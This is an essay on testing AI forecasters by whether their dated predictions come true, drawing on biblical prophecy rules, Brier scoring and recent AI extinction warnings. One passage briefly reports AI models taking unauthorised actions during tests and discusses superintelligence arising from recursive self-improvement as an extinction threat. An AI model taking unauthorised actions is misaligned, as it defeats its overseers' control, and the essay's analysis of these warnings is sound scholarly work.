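# Judging AI forecasters by whether their dated predictions come true

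## The rule in Deuteronomy and what a forecast needs before it can fail

Company heads, researchers, investors and campaigners publicly forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, by when, and how it will affect jobs, science or human survival. Other people act on these forecasts, but the forecasters contradict one another. One way to decide whom to believe is the fulfilment test, which judges a forecaster by whether the stated event happened by the stated date. An ancient version of this test appears in Deuteronomy, the fifth book of the Hebrew Bible, where Moses tells the Israelites how to recognise a prophet whom God did not send.

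### Two laws about prophets

Deuteronomy 18:20 sets the death penalty for a prophet who speaks for other gods, and also for one who claims to speak for God but delivers a message God never gave him. Listeners can't recognize the second kind by the god he names, so in verse 21 Moses anticipates their question about how to tell. He answers in verse 22 that "if the word does not come to pass or come true", in the translation on Biblia's *Deuteronomy 18:20–22*, God did not speak it. The prophet has spoken "presumptuously", and nobody need fear him.

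The rule assumes that whatever God announces will happen, so a prediction that fails did not come from God. But a prediction that succeeds may not have come from God either, because a man who guesses the result of a battle will be right about half the time. Bratcher's *Criteria of False Prophets* also reads the verse as a way to identify false prophets but not to confirm true ones.

The pastor Jeremiah Johnson predicted Donald Trump's first term before Trump led the Republican primaries, according to Christianity Today's *When Political Prophecies Don’t Come to Pass* (2020). Johnson then predicted that Trump would win again in 2020, and Trump lost. The rule in Deuteronomy does not treat a correct prediction, such as Johnson's for 2016, as proof that a prophet is reliable.

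Bratcher also makes the more radical claim that the verse does not concern specific predicted events at all. He argues that the surrounding chapters deal with diviners and foreign worship, so the prophet's whole message about God has to "prove true" over the long run of history. On that view a genuine prophet can get particular events wrong. This seems hard to reconcile with the problem the rule has to solve. Scriptural Mormonism's *The Jewish Study Bible on Deuteronomy 18:20-23* (2026) reproduces a commentary that ties the verse to prophets who make incompatible claims, such as whether a king will win a particular battle, so at least one of them must be wrong about a specific event. Forecasters today make a defence similar to Bratcher's when they miss the date but insist that they had the direction right.

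Five chapters earlier, Deuteronomy 13:1–5 (verses 2–6 in Hebrew Bibles) describes a prophet who predicts a sign that comes true, then invites the people to follow other gods. They must refuse, because God is testing their loyalty. Tigay (1996), in *Deuteronomy*, reads this as a limit on the authority of prophecy and miracles, because the ban on other gods is permanent and no successful prediction can lift it. He compares the passage to a Hittite treaty in which a king tells his vassal to trust a written message over the envoy who carries it if the two disagree.

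Later readers found it disturbing that a false prophet could be right. *Can a False Prophet Perform Miracles?* (Lockshin, 2018) collects their explanations. Rabbi Akiva held that the man must have been a true prophet once and gone bad afterwards. Rashbam, a twelfth-century French commentator, accepted that sorcery works. His contemporary Abraham ibn Ezra passed on a more mundane suggestion, that the false prophet had overheard a real one and repeated the prediction as his own, and copying is still an easy way to build a good record.

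According to the commentary that Scriptural Mormonism reproduces, the two laws are hard to reconcile. They are consistent if, under chapter 18, a failed prediction disqualifies a prophet but a successful one doesn't prove him genuine. Chapter 13 then adds a second test, based on what he preaches.

### Whether sincerity is a defence

The word "presumptuously" complicates the rule, because if it describes an attitude, a prophet who honestly believed his own message might escape condemnation. The biblical scholar Craig Keener writes in Christianity Today that the Hebrew usually involves insolent rebellion, and he denies that one mistaken prophecy makes a false prophet, any more than one mistake in teaching makes a false teacher. Bratcher and Hatton's *Translation commentary on Deuteronomy 18:20* also glosses the verb as arrogant or conceited. But some of the English versions on Bible Gateway's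 *Deuteronomy 18:22* have the prophet speaking "on his own authority" instead, which a humble man could also do.

The rabbis of the *Babylonian Talmud* took the word in this flatter sense, to mean prophesying what one has not heard, and applied it to a hard case. King Ahab of Israel asked some four hundred prophets whether to attack the town of Ramoth-gilead. All of them promised victory, and one, Zedekiah, made a pair of iron horns to act it out. Only Micaiah foresaw disaster, and he explained that a lying spirit had deceived the others. Zedekiah therefore believed his own prophecy, but the rabbis say he should still have scrutinised the forecasts around him. They reason that God may give one message to many prophets, but no two of them will phrase it identically, and these four hundred all used the same words. King Jehoshaphat of Judah, who was present, had pointed this out.

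According to Stone (2004), in *Truth and Illusion*, people are bad at telling a real revelation from a wish or a dream, so the rabbis required a prophet to check his own claim for error, using methods the law accepts. Zedekiah's failure to do this was something like negligence.

Whether a prediction failed does not depend on what the prophet believed. His beliefs may well affect whether he deserves punishment, and Keener's leniency applies to that question.

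The rule has a more practical weakness, which Yeshivat Har Etzion's *How Can We Know if a Prophecy Comes from God?* brings out from the same story: Ahab could not wait for the result of the war before deciding whether to fight it. Hearers need some provisional way to give credit. The *Babylonian Talmud* allows people to heed a prophet who offers no sign if he is already well established, which amounts to relying on a track record. For forecasts about AI, the equivalent is to look at how the same person did on earlier questions with nearer dates. (Warnings that people act on, as Nineveh did after Jonah's, raise a separate difficulty.)

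### AI spokespeople as prophets

Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue in *Prophetic memory* that the best-known voices on AI, among them OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the researcher Geoffrey Hinton, repeat the habits of the biblical prophets, mostly without knowing it. These figures speak at a time of crisis, warn of catastrophe, hold out the hope of rescue and present themselves as able to see what is coming. The three scholars call this inherited pattern "prophetic memory" and argue that its mixture of doom and salvation gives the industry much of its power, because it makes the technology look both frightening and unavoidable.

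Their evidence is a close reading of posts, interviews and press stories, which they found partly by searching for AI together with words like "apocalypse". Such a reading can show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is. They also draw some rather thin parallels. For example, they count Altman's "we'll see in the coming years" as an echo of the prophet as seer, though they concede that the phrase may sound commonplace.

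Their closing note gives the three main marks of a false prophet in biblical tradition: he spoke for the wrong god, he spoke for the right god without a commission, or his predictions failed. AI spokespeople already have an approved source of authority, AI itself, so only their predictions are left to check. The true prophets will emerge once their predictions come true, which may not happen.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes the same comparison. The programme notes for a podcast by McBrien, Véliz and Patja (2026) quote her belief that tech executives are "the new prophets". Her book *Prophecy* treats forecasts as tools that shape the future more than as neutral descriptions of it, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction*. If she is right, that is a further reason to check whether forecasts come true, because a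 forecast can move money and policy long before its date arrives.

Under the strict rule, one failed prediction discredits the forecaster. This rule applied to the prophet because he claimed a source that cannot be wrong, so a single miss was enough to disprove his claim. Hardly anyone who forecasts AI claims such a source. They offer fallible judgement, so a single miss is only some evidence against them.

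People also judged prophets by other signs. Pastore (2025), in *1 Kgs 13*, lists several that scholars have proposed, including the prophet's moral rectitude, his suffering and the agreement of his message with the Law, and finds none of them simple to apply. The modern counterpart of suffering would be personal sacrifice, as when a researcher gives up a large salary to sound a warning. Another sign is evident conviction, as when someone talks the same way in private and arranges his life around the prediction. Both are decent evidence that a forecaster believes what he says, but Zedekiah also believed his false prophecy.

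A forecaster's insincerity doesn't prove a forecast false either. In the story that Pastore analyses, an old prophet at Bethel lies to a colleague about a message from an angel, then delivers a genuine oracle of punishment against him. Lagerkvist and colleagues quote a 2023 CNN analysis which complains that executives warn the public that AI could cause human extinction while racing to build it. Altman signed such a warning in May 2023. The complaint is a fair criticism of the executives' candour or conduct, but hypocrisy on their part would not change the size of the risk.

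A forecaster can also have doctrinal standing, which is the credit a community gives him for holding its views, whatever his forecasts' record. Lagerkvist and colleagues describe two camps, the "accelerationists" who want AI to advance faster and the "doomers" who fear for human survival, and observe that individuals often belong to both. The sceptics, who think AI is oversold, belong on the list as a third camp. Members of any of these camps can keep listening to a forecaster who shares their views after he misses one date after another, and dismiss an outsider's correct forecast as luck.

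Putting doctrine first was at least justifiable in Deuteronomy 13, because the Israelites held their doctrine on separate grounds. They believed that God had brought them out of Egypt, and no prediction about the future could change that. The AI camps have no comparable grounds because they disagree largely about the future itself, so anyone who trusts a forecaster for belonging to the right camp has already assumed the answer.

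### What a forecast needs before it can fail

None of this helps if the prediction is too vague to be wrong. Dardaman and Gupta (2023), in *Asking Better Questions*, break a forecast into three steps: define a question with clear resolution criteria, give a number, and evaluate the result. Their model case is an election, which has a date and an official result. They explain that much public prediction doesn't work this way because established experts tend to owe their position to reputation, experience and skill at communicating, and have little incentive to risk it on a claim that could turn out false.

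Put more fully, a forecast needs five things before it can fail:

1. a defined event
2. a date
3. a measure that tells whether the event has happened
4. a judge, or an agreed source, to read the measure
5. a public record that the forecaster made beforehand

The resolution criteria are the written terms that cover the first four. A forecast is pre-registered when the forecaster publishes it with those terms fixed, before anyone knows the outcome.

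Well-known statements about AI often lack most of the items on this list. Lagerkvist and colleagues quote Altman, who in 2016 saw no reason why hardware "capable of replicating my brain" should not exist in about thirteen years. That gives a rough date, 2029, but no way to tell whether a given machine qualifies. They also quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the danger of AI, who told *The Guardian* in 2024 that humanity's remaining time looked "more like five years than 50", then added that it could be two, or ten. The event is clear enough, but the forecast has no firm deadline, and nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Biblical prophecy could also lack a deadline. Fabrikant-Burke (2026), in *Who Are the “False Prophets” in the Book of Jeremiah?*, notes that Jeremiah promised release from Babylon "on that day", which left room for his rival Hananiah to announce it within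 two years.

A vague sentence can be repaired, and doing so shows what each of the five items does. In September 2022, in an interview that Lagerkvist and colleagues reproduce, Altman told the investor Reid Hoffman that in the coming years language models would bring "a serious challenge to Google for the first time" in search. This prediction can fairly be counted as either a hit or a miss. An admirer can count it as a hit because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three months later and huge numbers of people started using it. A critic can count it as a miss because Google's search revenue kept rising in 2023 and 2024.

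The event comes first. "A serious challenge" might mean a popular rival, or it might mean that Google loses business. Suppose it means lost business. The date is next: "the coming years" can become the five calendar years from 2023 to 2027. For the measure, Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes its search revenue every year, and "lost business" can mean that the figure is lower than the year before. The judge is then Alphabet's audited annual report, with a named outsider to rule on the matter if the company changes how it reports the figure. Last, the forecaster posts all this in September 2022, on a dated page that he cannot quietly edit. The sentence now reads:

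> For at least one calendar year from 2023 to 2027, Alphabet's annual report will show less revenue from Google search than in the year before.

This forecast can fail, but it is narrower than what Altman said. A recession could cut Google's advertising income even if AI had no effect, and the forecast would succeed for the wrong reason. Or Google could meet the challenge with its own language models and earn more than ever. The forecast would then fail, although Altman allowed for this outcome when he said "Maybe Google will do it themselves." A careful forecaster would register two or three measures, perhaps including the number of people who use a rival product, and say beforehand how they combine.

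Nobody can now score Altman against these terms, because he never agreed to them. A critic who sets the criteria after the event is as free to choose the verdict as a forecaster who never set any.

### Forecasts that give a probability

The repaired sentence still lacks the number that Dardaman and Gupta ask for. Most forecasters aren't certain an event will happen, and the honest way to say so is with a probabilistic forecast, which gives the event a chance, such as 30%. Words like "could" and "likely" are poor substitutes because a speaker can later interpret them to fit either outcome.

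But a single outcome can't refute a forecast stated as a probability, unless that probability is 0% or 100%. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance has allowed one chance in five that it won't happen, so evidence that he is wrong has to come from a run of forecasts.

One measure of the run is its calibration, or how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A common way to score the whole record is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

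Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events 80% each, and eight of them happen.

- For each of the eight, the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, which makes 0.32 in all.
- For each of the two that did not happen, the gap is 0.8 and its square is 0.64, which makes 1.28.
- The total is 1.60, and a tenth of that is a Brier score of 0.16.

The forecaster has beaten someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. He has also beaten a bolder colleague who gave all ten events 100% and averaged 0.20, with eight perfect scores and two of the worst possible. Both backed the same events and missed the same two, but the colleague scored worse because he claimed a certainty he did not have.

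Forecasting skill includes both calibration and the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who gave 95% to the eight events that happened and 10% to the two that didn't would score 0.004.

The Brier score also encourages sincerity in a way the ancient tests could not. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability p, but announces q. The score he should expect is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest, and therefore best, when q equals p. Overstating or understating his confidence worsens his score on average, so he has a reason to be sincere even though nobody can check what he believes.

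If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, each of the same ten events has an 80% chance of happening, and the probability that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. In the other 89% of cases he has at least one miss, and the strict rule disqualifies him. Over a long enough career, it would disqualify nearly every good forecaster. The survivors would mostly be people who forecast rarely, stuck to near-certainties, or kept their terms vague.

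A fairer way to judge the record is to compare how likely different forecasters would be to produce it. Suppose a pretender also says 80% every time, but the events happen only half the time. The calibrated forecaster gets exactly eight out of ten about 30% of the time, and the pretender about 4%. The calibrated forecaster is therefore about seven times as likely to produce a record of eight hits and two misses, so the record is evidence of calibration despite the misses. Ten forecasts are still not many, and even the calibrated forecaster will get six or fewer right about one time in eight through bad luck.

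The strict rule still works against people who claim certainty. Christianity Today reports that in late October 2020 the broadcaster Pat Robertson said, "Without question, Trump is going to win the election." That is a forecast of 100% with a date and an official result, so one miss refutes it. *The Economist*'s final forecast for the same election, which Dardaman and Gupta reproduce, gave Trump a 3% chance. A Trump win would have counted heavily against the magazine's model but would not have strictly refuted it.

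The sums above assume that the ten events are independent, but forecasts about AI often aren't. If they all depend on whether the systems keep improving at the present rate, they will tend to come true together or fail together. If all ten depend entirely on a single development with an 80% chance, the forecaster has an 80% chance of a perfect record and a 20% chance of total failure, and he has in effect made only one forecast. The same problem arises with a crowd of forecasters who have all read the same few essays. Jehoshaphat had more or less this objection to the four hundred prophets. A record is worth more when its questions depend on different causes and some of them can be checked early.

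## Prophecies of disaster and the problem of warnings that work

### Jonah's forty days

The Bible's best-known failed prediction comes from a true prophet. In *Jonah, Chapter 3*, as translated by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), God sends Jonah to Nineveh, where he announces, without conditions, "Forty days more and Nineveh shall be overthrown." The people believe him and fast, and the king orders everyone to give up violence and makes even the animals wear sackcloth. The king doesn't know if this will help ("Who knows?"), but God sees the change and spares the city. The forecast had a defined event and a deadline, so anyone could check it on the forty-first day and see that the city was still standing.

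Rabbi Jonathan Sacks, Britain's chief rabbi until 2013, offers two explanations for Jonah's fury. Jonah may have thought that wicked people deserved their punishment, or he may have minded looking a fool. The biblical scholar Uriel Simon, quoted in Scriptural Mormonism (2016), describes a reading in which Jonah ran away from his mission because he feared for his credibility. He had earlier correctly foretold that King Jeroboam II would win back Israel's lost territory, so he had a record to protect. On this reading, Jonah had the same incentive as modern forecasters not to give warnings, because a warning that works will look like a failed prediction.

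Like Jonah's, other biblical prophecies did not come true. The scholars Ian Young and Thomas Elms list some in a passage reproduced in Scriptural Mormonism's *Ian Young and Thomas J. Elms on the Common Evangelical Abuse* (2026). Isaiah told King Hezekiah flatly that he would die of his illness, but Hezekiah prayed and God gave him fifteen more years. Ezekiel foretold that Nebuchadnezzar, king of Babylon, would conquer the city of Tyre, and sixteen years later admitted that the siege had failed. The Tyre case is harder to explain, because Young and Elms mention no repentance that could account for the failure.

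### Hananiah's two years

The people of Jerusalem had to choose between two prophets who contradicted each other. Nebuchadnezzar had carried off the temple's vessels and many of Judah's people, including its former king, Jeconiah. According to USCCB's *Jeremiah, Chapter 28*, the prophet Hananiah promised in the temple that God would bring them all back "within two years". Jeremiah, who had been urging the nation to submit to Babylon, answered that he hoped so. But he added that earlier prophets had mostly foretold war and disaster, and that people can recognise a prophet of peace only when his prophecy comes true.

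Hananiah's forecast suited the fulfilment test because it gave a date and events that anyone could observe. But the people, like Ahab before his war, had to decide what to do long before they knew the outcome.

In the meantime, Jeremiah offered his listeners something like a base rate. Most prophets had foretold trouble, so a prophet who foretold relief carried the burden of proof. Joseph ibn Caspi, a fourteenth-century commentator whose discussion appears in translation in *How is the failed negative prophecy exclusion encoded in Shofetim?* (2011), takes this as an appeal to numbers, with Isaiah, Micah and others on one side and Hananiah alone on the other. The earlier prophets' agreement is better evidence than that of Ahab's four hundred prophets, who all spoke on the same day in the same words. Sacks adds that Hananiah was telling people what they wanted to hear. That is a reason to be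 suspicious of his prophecy, but it doesn't show that the prophecy was false.

Jeremiah then predicted that Hananiah would die "this very year". Hananiah had made his promise in the fifth month, and he died in the seventh. Anyone who had put off judging the two men now had a result to judge by, some twenty-two months before Hananiah's own deadline. The result bore only indirectly on Babylon, but it tested what the two prophets disagreed about, which was whether God spoke through Jeremiah.

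Even this forecast's deadline could be disputed. The notes to *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 10*, an annotated legal text on the website of the Jewish organisation Chabad, retell a story from the Jerusalem Talmud. Hananiah, dying on the last day of the year, told his sons to hide his death for one day so that Jeremiah's prediction would seem wrong.

### Maimonides' asymmetry

The standard solution to these cases comes from Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher. His *Yesodei HaTorah* ("Foundations of the Torah") requires a prophet to predict the future many times, and a single error, even in a small matter, exposes him as false. But in 10:4 Maimonides exempts predictions of harm. If a prophet foretells a death, a war or a famine and it doesn't come, the failure is not evidence against him, because God is merciful and may have forgiven people who repented, as at Nineveh, or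 suspended the sentence, as with Hezekiah. A failed promise of good does expose a false prophet, because God never revokes a good decree, even a conditional one. Maimonides reads Jeremiah's reply to Hananiah as a statement of this rule.

The Chabad notes give Maimonides' reasoning, from another work, for why God should keep promises more reliably than threats. If God could withdraw a promise that a prophet had made in public, any false prophet could explain a failed prediction by saying that the people had not deserved the blessing, and nobody could test prophets. (Private promises may lapse, which is why the patriarch Jacob could still be afraid after God had promised to protect him.) The argument is odd because it starts from the need for a test and concludes that God must act in whatever way keeps the test usable.

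Sacks accepts the rule and goes further. He says that a prophet of doom does not really predict at all, because people are free to change and the prophet announces a catastrophe in order to prevent it: "If a prophecy comes true it has failed." He also concedes that this allows anyone to foretell calamity without risking his reputation.

The rule is hard to reconcile with the Book of Jeremiah itself. In USCCB's *Jeremiah, Chapter 18*, God compares himself to a potter who can rework his clay. He says he will change his mind about destroying a nation if it turns from evil, and about building one up if it does evil. So promises can lapse just as threats can, and Hananiah's supporters could have said after two years that Judah had forfeited its rescue. The translator of ibn Caspi mentions a reading that would preserve the rule, in which the passage describes what God privately intends and not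 what a prophet has announced. But the wording of the passage doesn't require that reading.

The story about Hananiah's sons does not fit the rule either. Jeremiah had predicted a death, which is a harm, so on Maimonides' view a failed prediction would not have counted against him. Hiding the body makes sense only if people thought a failure would discredit him.

The commentator J.R. Dummelow, in a passage from Scriptural Mormonism's *J.R. Dummelow on the Contingent Nature of Biblical Prophecy* (2020), holds that every prophecy, whether threat or promise, is conditional, even when the prophet states no condition. This explains why Jonah's prophecy failed, but it would explain any other failed prophecy just as well.

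Ibn Caspi instead asks whether the prophet stated the condition. If he did, his hearers can check whether the condition held and the event followed, and judge him accordingly, whether he predicted good or bad. If he spoke in absolute terms, they cannot tell whether God had an unspoken condition in mind, so no court may execute him and they must leave him to God. This lets a prophet escape judgement by leaving the condition out, which may be acceptable in a court with the power of life and death. Someone who only wants to know whom to believe can refuse to give a forecaster credit for a claim he left untestable.

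Ibn Caspi also argues that an unconditional threat does no harm, because it frightens people into examining their conduct, whereas an unconditional promise makes them complacent. So people who issue warnings have the strongest incentive to leave the condition out, and they may do so with good intentions.

### Telling a heeded warning from a wrong one

Most warnings about AI are, like Jonah's, conditional forecasts, though the speaker often doesn't state the condition. "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2035" usually means that it will do so if companies and governments carry on roughly as they are. If they carry on and there is no catastrophe by then, the warning was wrong, or at least the danger was smaller or slower than the forecaster thought. If they change course and there is no catastrophe, the forecaster may still have been right, and the warning may be one reason nothing happened.

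When some people wanted to execute Jeremiah for foretelling Jerusalem's ruin, the city's elders cited the precedent of Micah (Jeremiah 26, USCCB translation). About a century earlier, Micah had said that Zion would become a ploughed field, and it had not. The elders explained that King Hezekiah had feared God and pleaded with him, and God had relented. This is more than Maimonides requires, because the elders named the person who had acted and what he did, rather than only saying that God is merciful. Nobody could name a similar person and action to explain the outcome of Ezekiel's prediction about Tyre.

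The elders showed that somebody heeded Micah, but not that Jerusalem would have fallen otherwise. Three kinds of evidence can help a judge decide whether a disaster would have happened without the warning. The first is a condition that the forecaster wrote down beforehand, so that he can't invent it after the miss. It should specify what would count as heeding the warning, by when, and how much would be enough. The second is a record of people acting early enough, and on a large enough scale, to have plausibly made the difference. A single safety committee would not explain the absence of a catastrophe. The third is a set of dated intermediate events that should occur if the forecaster has understood the causes of the disaster, even if somebody later prevents it.

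The Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K) may be an example of a warning that worked. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the date as 1900. An article from the Manhattan Institute mocks the prophets of this disaster but grants that their story was "specific enough to be proved wrong". Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* accepts that the repairs may explain this in countries that invested seriously, then considers the countries that did not. If they got through just as easily, the danger was probably smaller than the warnings implied, although a country that did little could still benefit from software that suppliers abroad had already fixed. Engineers could check the danger more directly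 by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired program and watching what it did.

AI extinction allows no such comparison, since no country could serve as the unprepared case. It therefore matters more that forecasts state in writing what response they assume. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends giving two forecasts, one assuming that society doesn't respond and one assuming that it does. A climate scientist can then give a frightening number for the first case without ruling out the second. The essay also suggests that some of the huge disagreement about AI risk comes from people assuming different responses without saying so. One person expects strict regulation and another expects none, but they compare their percentages as though they were answering the same question.

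A reader's comment under the essay corrects it on one point. A forecast that affects its own outcome can still be accurate if the forecaster allows for the effect. Suppose a disaster has a 40% chance if nobody issues a warning, and every ten points in the published forecast scare people into cutting the real chance by three points. A published forecast of q then produces a real chance of 0.4 − 0.3q, which equals the forecast when q is about 31%. A forecast of 40% would be too high, because the real chance would fall to 28%. In practice nobody knows how strongly people will react, which is a good reason to publish the two conditional numbers instead.

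### Evan Hubinger's 10%

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger's own estimate of the chance was greater than 10 percent "within the next decade", according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

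Hubinger's warning is better than most public warnings, since it has an event, a number and a deadline of about September 2036. But it's less precise than it looks. Coxon had written that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), so Hubinger was agreeing with a post whose deadline falls several years before his own. "Greater than 10%" is also only a lower bound, so it covers both 11% and 90%. And he didn't say whether he meant the chance if the companies continue as they are, or the chance after allowing for everything people might do to prevent it. He could later say that the world had heeded him only if he meant the first.

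Suppose he meant exactly 10%. If humanity is still here in 2036, his Brier penalty is 0.1 squared, or 0.01, compared with the 0.25 that a 50% forecast gets whatever happens. If AI kills everyone, his penalty is 0.81, but nobody is left to score the forecast.

This also removes the forecaster's incentive to announce what he believes. If he believes the probability of disaster is p and announces q, his expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The first term applies only if the disaster happens, and then everyone is dead and nobody records the score. The remaining term, (1 − p)q², is best when q is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about his record would announce that there is no risk, whatever he believed.

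A bystander would not learn much from survival either. A reader in 2026 might give equal weight to Hubinger's 10% and a critic's zero. Survival is certain if the critic is right and 90% likely if Hubinger is. If 2036 passes safely, the reader should lower the weight he gives Hubinger's view only from 50% to about 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

Jake Gold, a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that Hubinger should not have given a number. He says the public hears "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert measurement, though it rests on no data or model and no field has a record of predicting such events. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates at least had earlier outbreaks for comparison. Gold wants people to warn about the dangers and explain how things could go wrong, without a made-up probability.

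Nobody will ever usefully score Hubinger's number, so it lacks most of the usual advantage of numbers over words like "could". Listeners can still learn from it how worried he is, since 10% expresses far more worry than 0.1%. It should be given about as much weight as any other personal judgement by a well-informed person.

Agreement from other researchers doesn't add much support to Hubinger's estimate either. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave 5% to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. These answers show that Hubinger's view is not eccentric, but the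 respondents had much the same arguments to go on, and none of them has a record of forecasting extinctions.

A future judge would also need to know how people responded to the warning, and as of September 2026 the response was mixed. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions during tests. But OpenAI had also begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. If development continues at that pace and nothing terrible happens by 2036, Hubinger's defenders couldn't plausibly credit a short pause in 2026, though they could more plausibly credit a binding international halt if one began in 2028.

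### Whether pessimists escape the test

If a decade without disaster barely weakens a pessimist's case, and he can always say that people listened, it seems that nothing could ever count against him. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a version of this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They object that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lacks the evidence its title leads a reader to expect. The three run the AI company Mechanize and so have a commercial interest in the answer, but their complaint still needs a reply.

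The book meets ibn Caspi's requirement because its central claim, quoted in segyges's *counting arguments and ai*, states its condition: if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. But stating the condition does not help anyone judge the forecast. The only decisive test is to build such an AI, and if the claim is true, nobody would survive to see the result.

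The objection doesn't hold for a pessimist who is confident about a near date, because survival past that date counts heavily against him. If Hubinger had said 90%, survival to 2036 would have cut the undecided reader's confidence in him from 50% to about 9%, unless people had taken serious action in the meantime. Survival does little to discredit moderate forecasts or those with distant dates.

We can still test the causal claims behind these warnings. According to GDN Online, Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out, but he did name the route he fears. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes a follow-up in which he calls the risk from present models low and says he worries about superintelligence "arising from recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. He says this is happening faster than Anthropic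 expected. He had also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

So the warning depends on at least three claims: self-improvement will produce superintelligence within the decade, nobody will have learned to align it by then, and an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Hubinger could turn the first into a dated forecast by registering a probability that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will design, train and evaluate a more capable successor without a human making any technical decision. A named outside evaluator would judge the result. The second could become a forecast about whether new models still take forbidden actions in a fixed set of tests. He should also write down that the first forecast is void if companies halt research on self-improving AI before the date.

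The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes a systematic search for questions of this sort. The institute's researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who have exceptional records on general forecasting questions. They asked each for a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then looked for earlier events that would change it, which produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, and the researchers used these to calculate how much each answer could be expected to shift a forecast of extinction. On average, the questions from the interviews that resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

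One of the indicators listed by the forecasting site Mantic is an "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" before 2030. Another is whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) published the final question with four of the most informative indicators, and defined the catastrophe as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Users can also forecast how likely the catastrophe is if an indicator occurs and if it doesn't.

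These pairs of forecasts make it harder for a pessimist to avoid being tested. Suppose he gives extinction a 10% chance, and a certain warning sign a 30% chance of appearing by 2030. If seeing the sign would raise his estimate to 24%, then not seeing it must lower his estimate to 4%, because 0.3 × 24% plus 0.7 × 4% is 10%. He can't count the sign as support if it appears and ignore its absence if it doesn't. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic, who has to say in advance which events would worry him. He can say that nothing before 2030 would change his mind, but then he can't cite anything that happens before 2030 as evidence for his view.

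Even good indicators may settle less than people hope. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a sceptical group that put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their beliefs, and neither substantially changed its forecast. Part of the difficulty is that no one can safely test the last step in the argument, from an unaligned superintelligence to everyone's death. If Hubinger is right about self-improvement and about the lack of an alignment method, he will have earned more trust on both subjects, but he will still have to argue for that last step.

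## Eminent researchers who missed their dates: Simon, Minsky and Hinton

Hubinger's deadline is still ten years away, but some founders of AI research made predictions whose deadlines passed long ago. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and Geoffrey Hinton all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Simon and Hinton also won Nobel prizes. If eminence in a field helps someone predict when its advances will come, their forecasts should have been better than most.

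### A chess champion by 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints the speech's four predictions for the next ten years. The best known is that "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" by then, "unless the rules bar it from competition".

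The deadline was therefore November 1967. In 1968 the strongest chess programs still played well below master level, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, almost forty years after the forecast rather than the ten Simon and Newell predicted. Even then Deep Blue did not become champion, because Kasparov's title was not at stake. The exception about the rules doesn't excuse the missed date, because in 1967 no computer would have come near the title even if it had been allowed to compete.

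Simon and Newell's other predictions are much harder to grade. They said a computer would discover and prove "an important new mathematical theorem", but didn't name anyone to judge its importance. Computers have since done this, though not by 1967. They also said a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon mentioned in the same speech that a machine at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that "a competent judge" found the result aesthetically interesting, so a lenient critic might have considered the prediction almost fulfilled already. The last prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". This could hardly fail, because most psychological theories that aren't programs are qualitative statements.

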